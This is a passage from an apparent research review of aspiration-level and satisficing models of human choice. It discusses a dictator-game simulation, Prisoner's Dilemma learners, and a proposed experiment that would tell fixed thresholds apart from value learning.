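Standards in these tasks therefore rose more readily than they fell. The cause is less certain, because rewards pushed the standard up while waiting pushed it down, and people may process the two differently. Garrett and Daw also note that people in other foraging tasks tend to stay too long with a declining source of reward. If uneven updating also caused this, standards in those tasks would have to fall more readily than they rise.

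A model can also match people's behaviour without showing how fast their aspirations move. *The emergence of altruism as a social norm* (Pereda, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2017) simulated 1,000 players of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Each player's aspiration, A, was the share it expected to receive. After receiving a donation, a player moved both A and its own future donation toward that amount, but never planned to keep less than A for itself.

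Most simulated players ended up giving 30–40%. With enough random variation added, the average was 27%, close to what people give in experiments. Learning rates from 0.2 to 0.8 produced much the same result, so researchers cannot infer the speed of updating from average donations. The model's formula also makes an A below one half rise more readily than it falls, which is an assumption, not a finding about people.

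### Telling the explanations apart

Aspirations are hard to identify from choices alone because a value learner's estimate for an unused option can work like an aspiration level A, as it does for Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer could mistake this estimate for a fixed A, or for a moving A if it changes each time the learner tries that option.

Some models combine the two ideas. *Stochastic satisficing account of confidence in uncertain value-based decisions* (2018) includes value learners whose estimate for an unchosen option drifts toward a personal threshold, much as a neglected arm's estimate drifts toward A in Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS). Other models add a moving aspiration to win-stay, lose-shift. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* (2016) counts a payoff as a win if it is at least as high as the previous one, as is common.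 This is the YESTERDAY rule with some randomness added.

Even when A is fixed, its estimated value depends on the rest of the model. Ezaki and colleagues needed an A between S and P to get moody cooperation. An earlier model by Giulio Cimini and Angel Sánchez, in which players learn how strongly to respond to their neighbours, produced the same behaviour with A in Pavlov's range. In Garrett and Daw's experiments, letting the standard rise and fall at different speeds raised its estimated value. The fit then required a general bias toward accepting offers, whereas with a single speed it had required a bias toward rejecting them.

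An experiment could separate the explanations by showing people what each of two options would have paid and, once they have settled on the better one, changing the payoffs in two ways.

| Change in payoffs | Fixed A | A that follows own payoffs | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options fall by the same amount, to below A | Keeps switching | Switches until A has fallen | Stays with the better option |
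| The unused option becomes the better one | Stays | Stays | Switches |

Showing all the payoffs is essential. Without them, a value learner would also switch for a while after the first change, because its estimate for the unused option would be out of date. Zid and colleagues recommend showing all the payoffs in future experiments, but warn that people might then apply a threshold to the difference between the two payoffs, which would look like value comparison.

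Existing studies have used parts of this design. In *Minimizing Losses and Maximizing Gains*, Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen compared bandits in which people could only win, only lose, or do either, and found that people explored less when they could only win. An aspiration near zero would explain this, but so would greater attention to losses.

Adding a third option gives another way to distinguish value learners from simple threshold learners. After leaving a disappointing option, a value learner should favour the better of the other two, while a simple threshold learner picks between them at random. In Zid and colleagues' three-option experiment, only 2–8% of people reliably favoured the better alternative, depending on the method of analysis, and about 2.5% would appear to do so by chance. Some others favoured the worse alternative, which neither model predicts.
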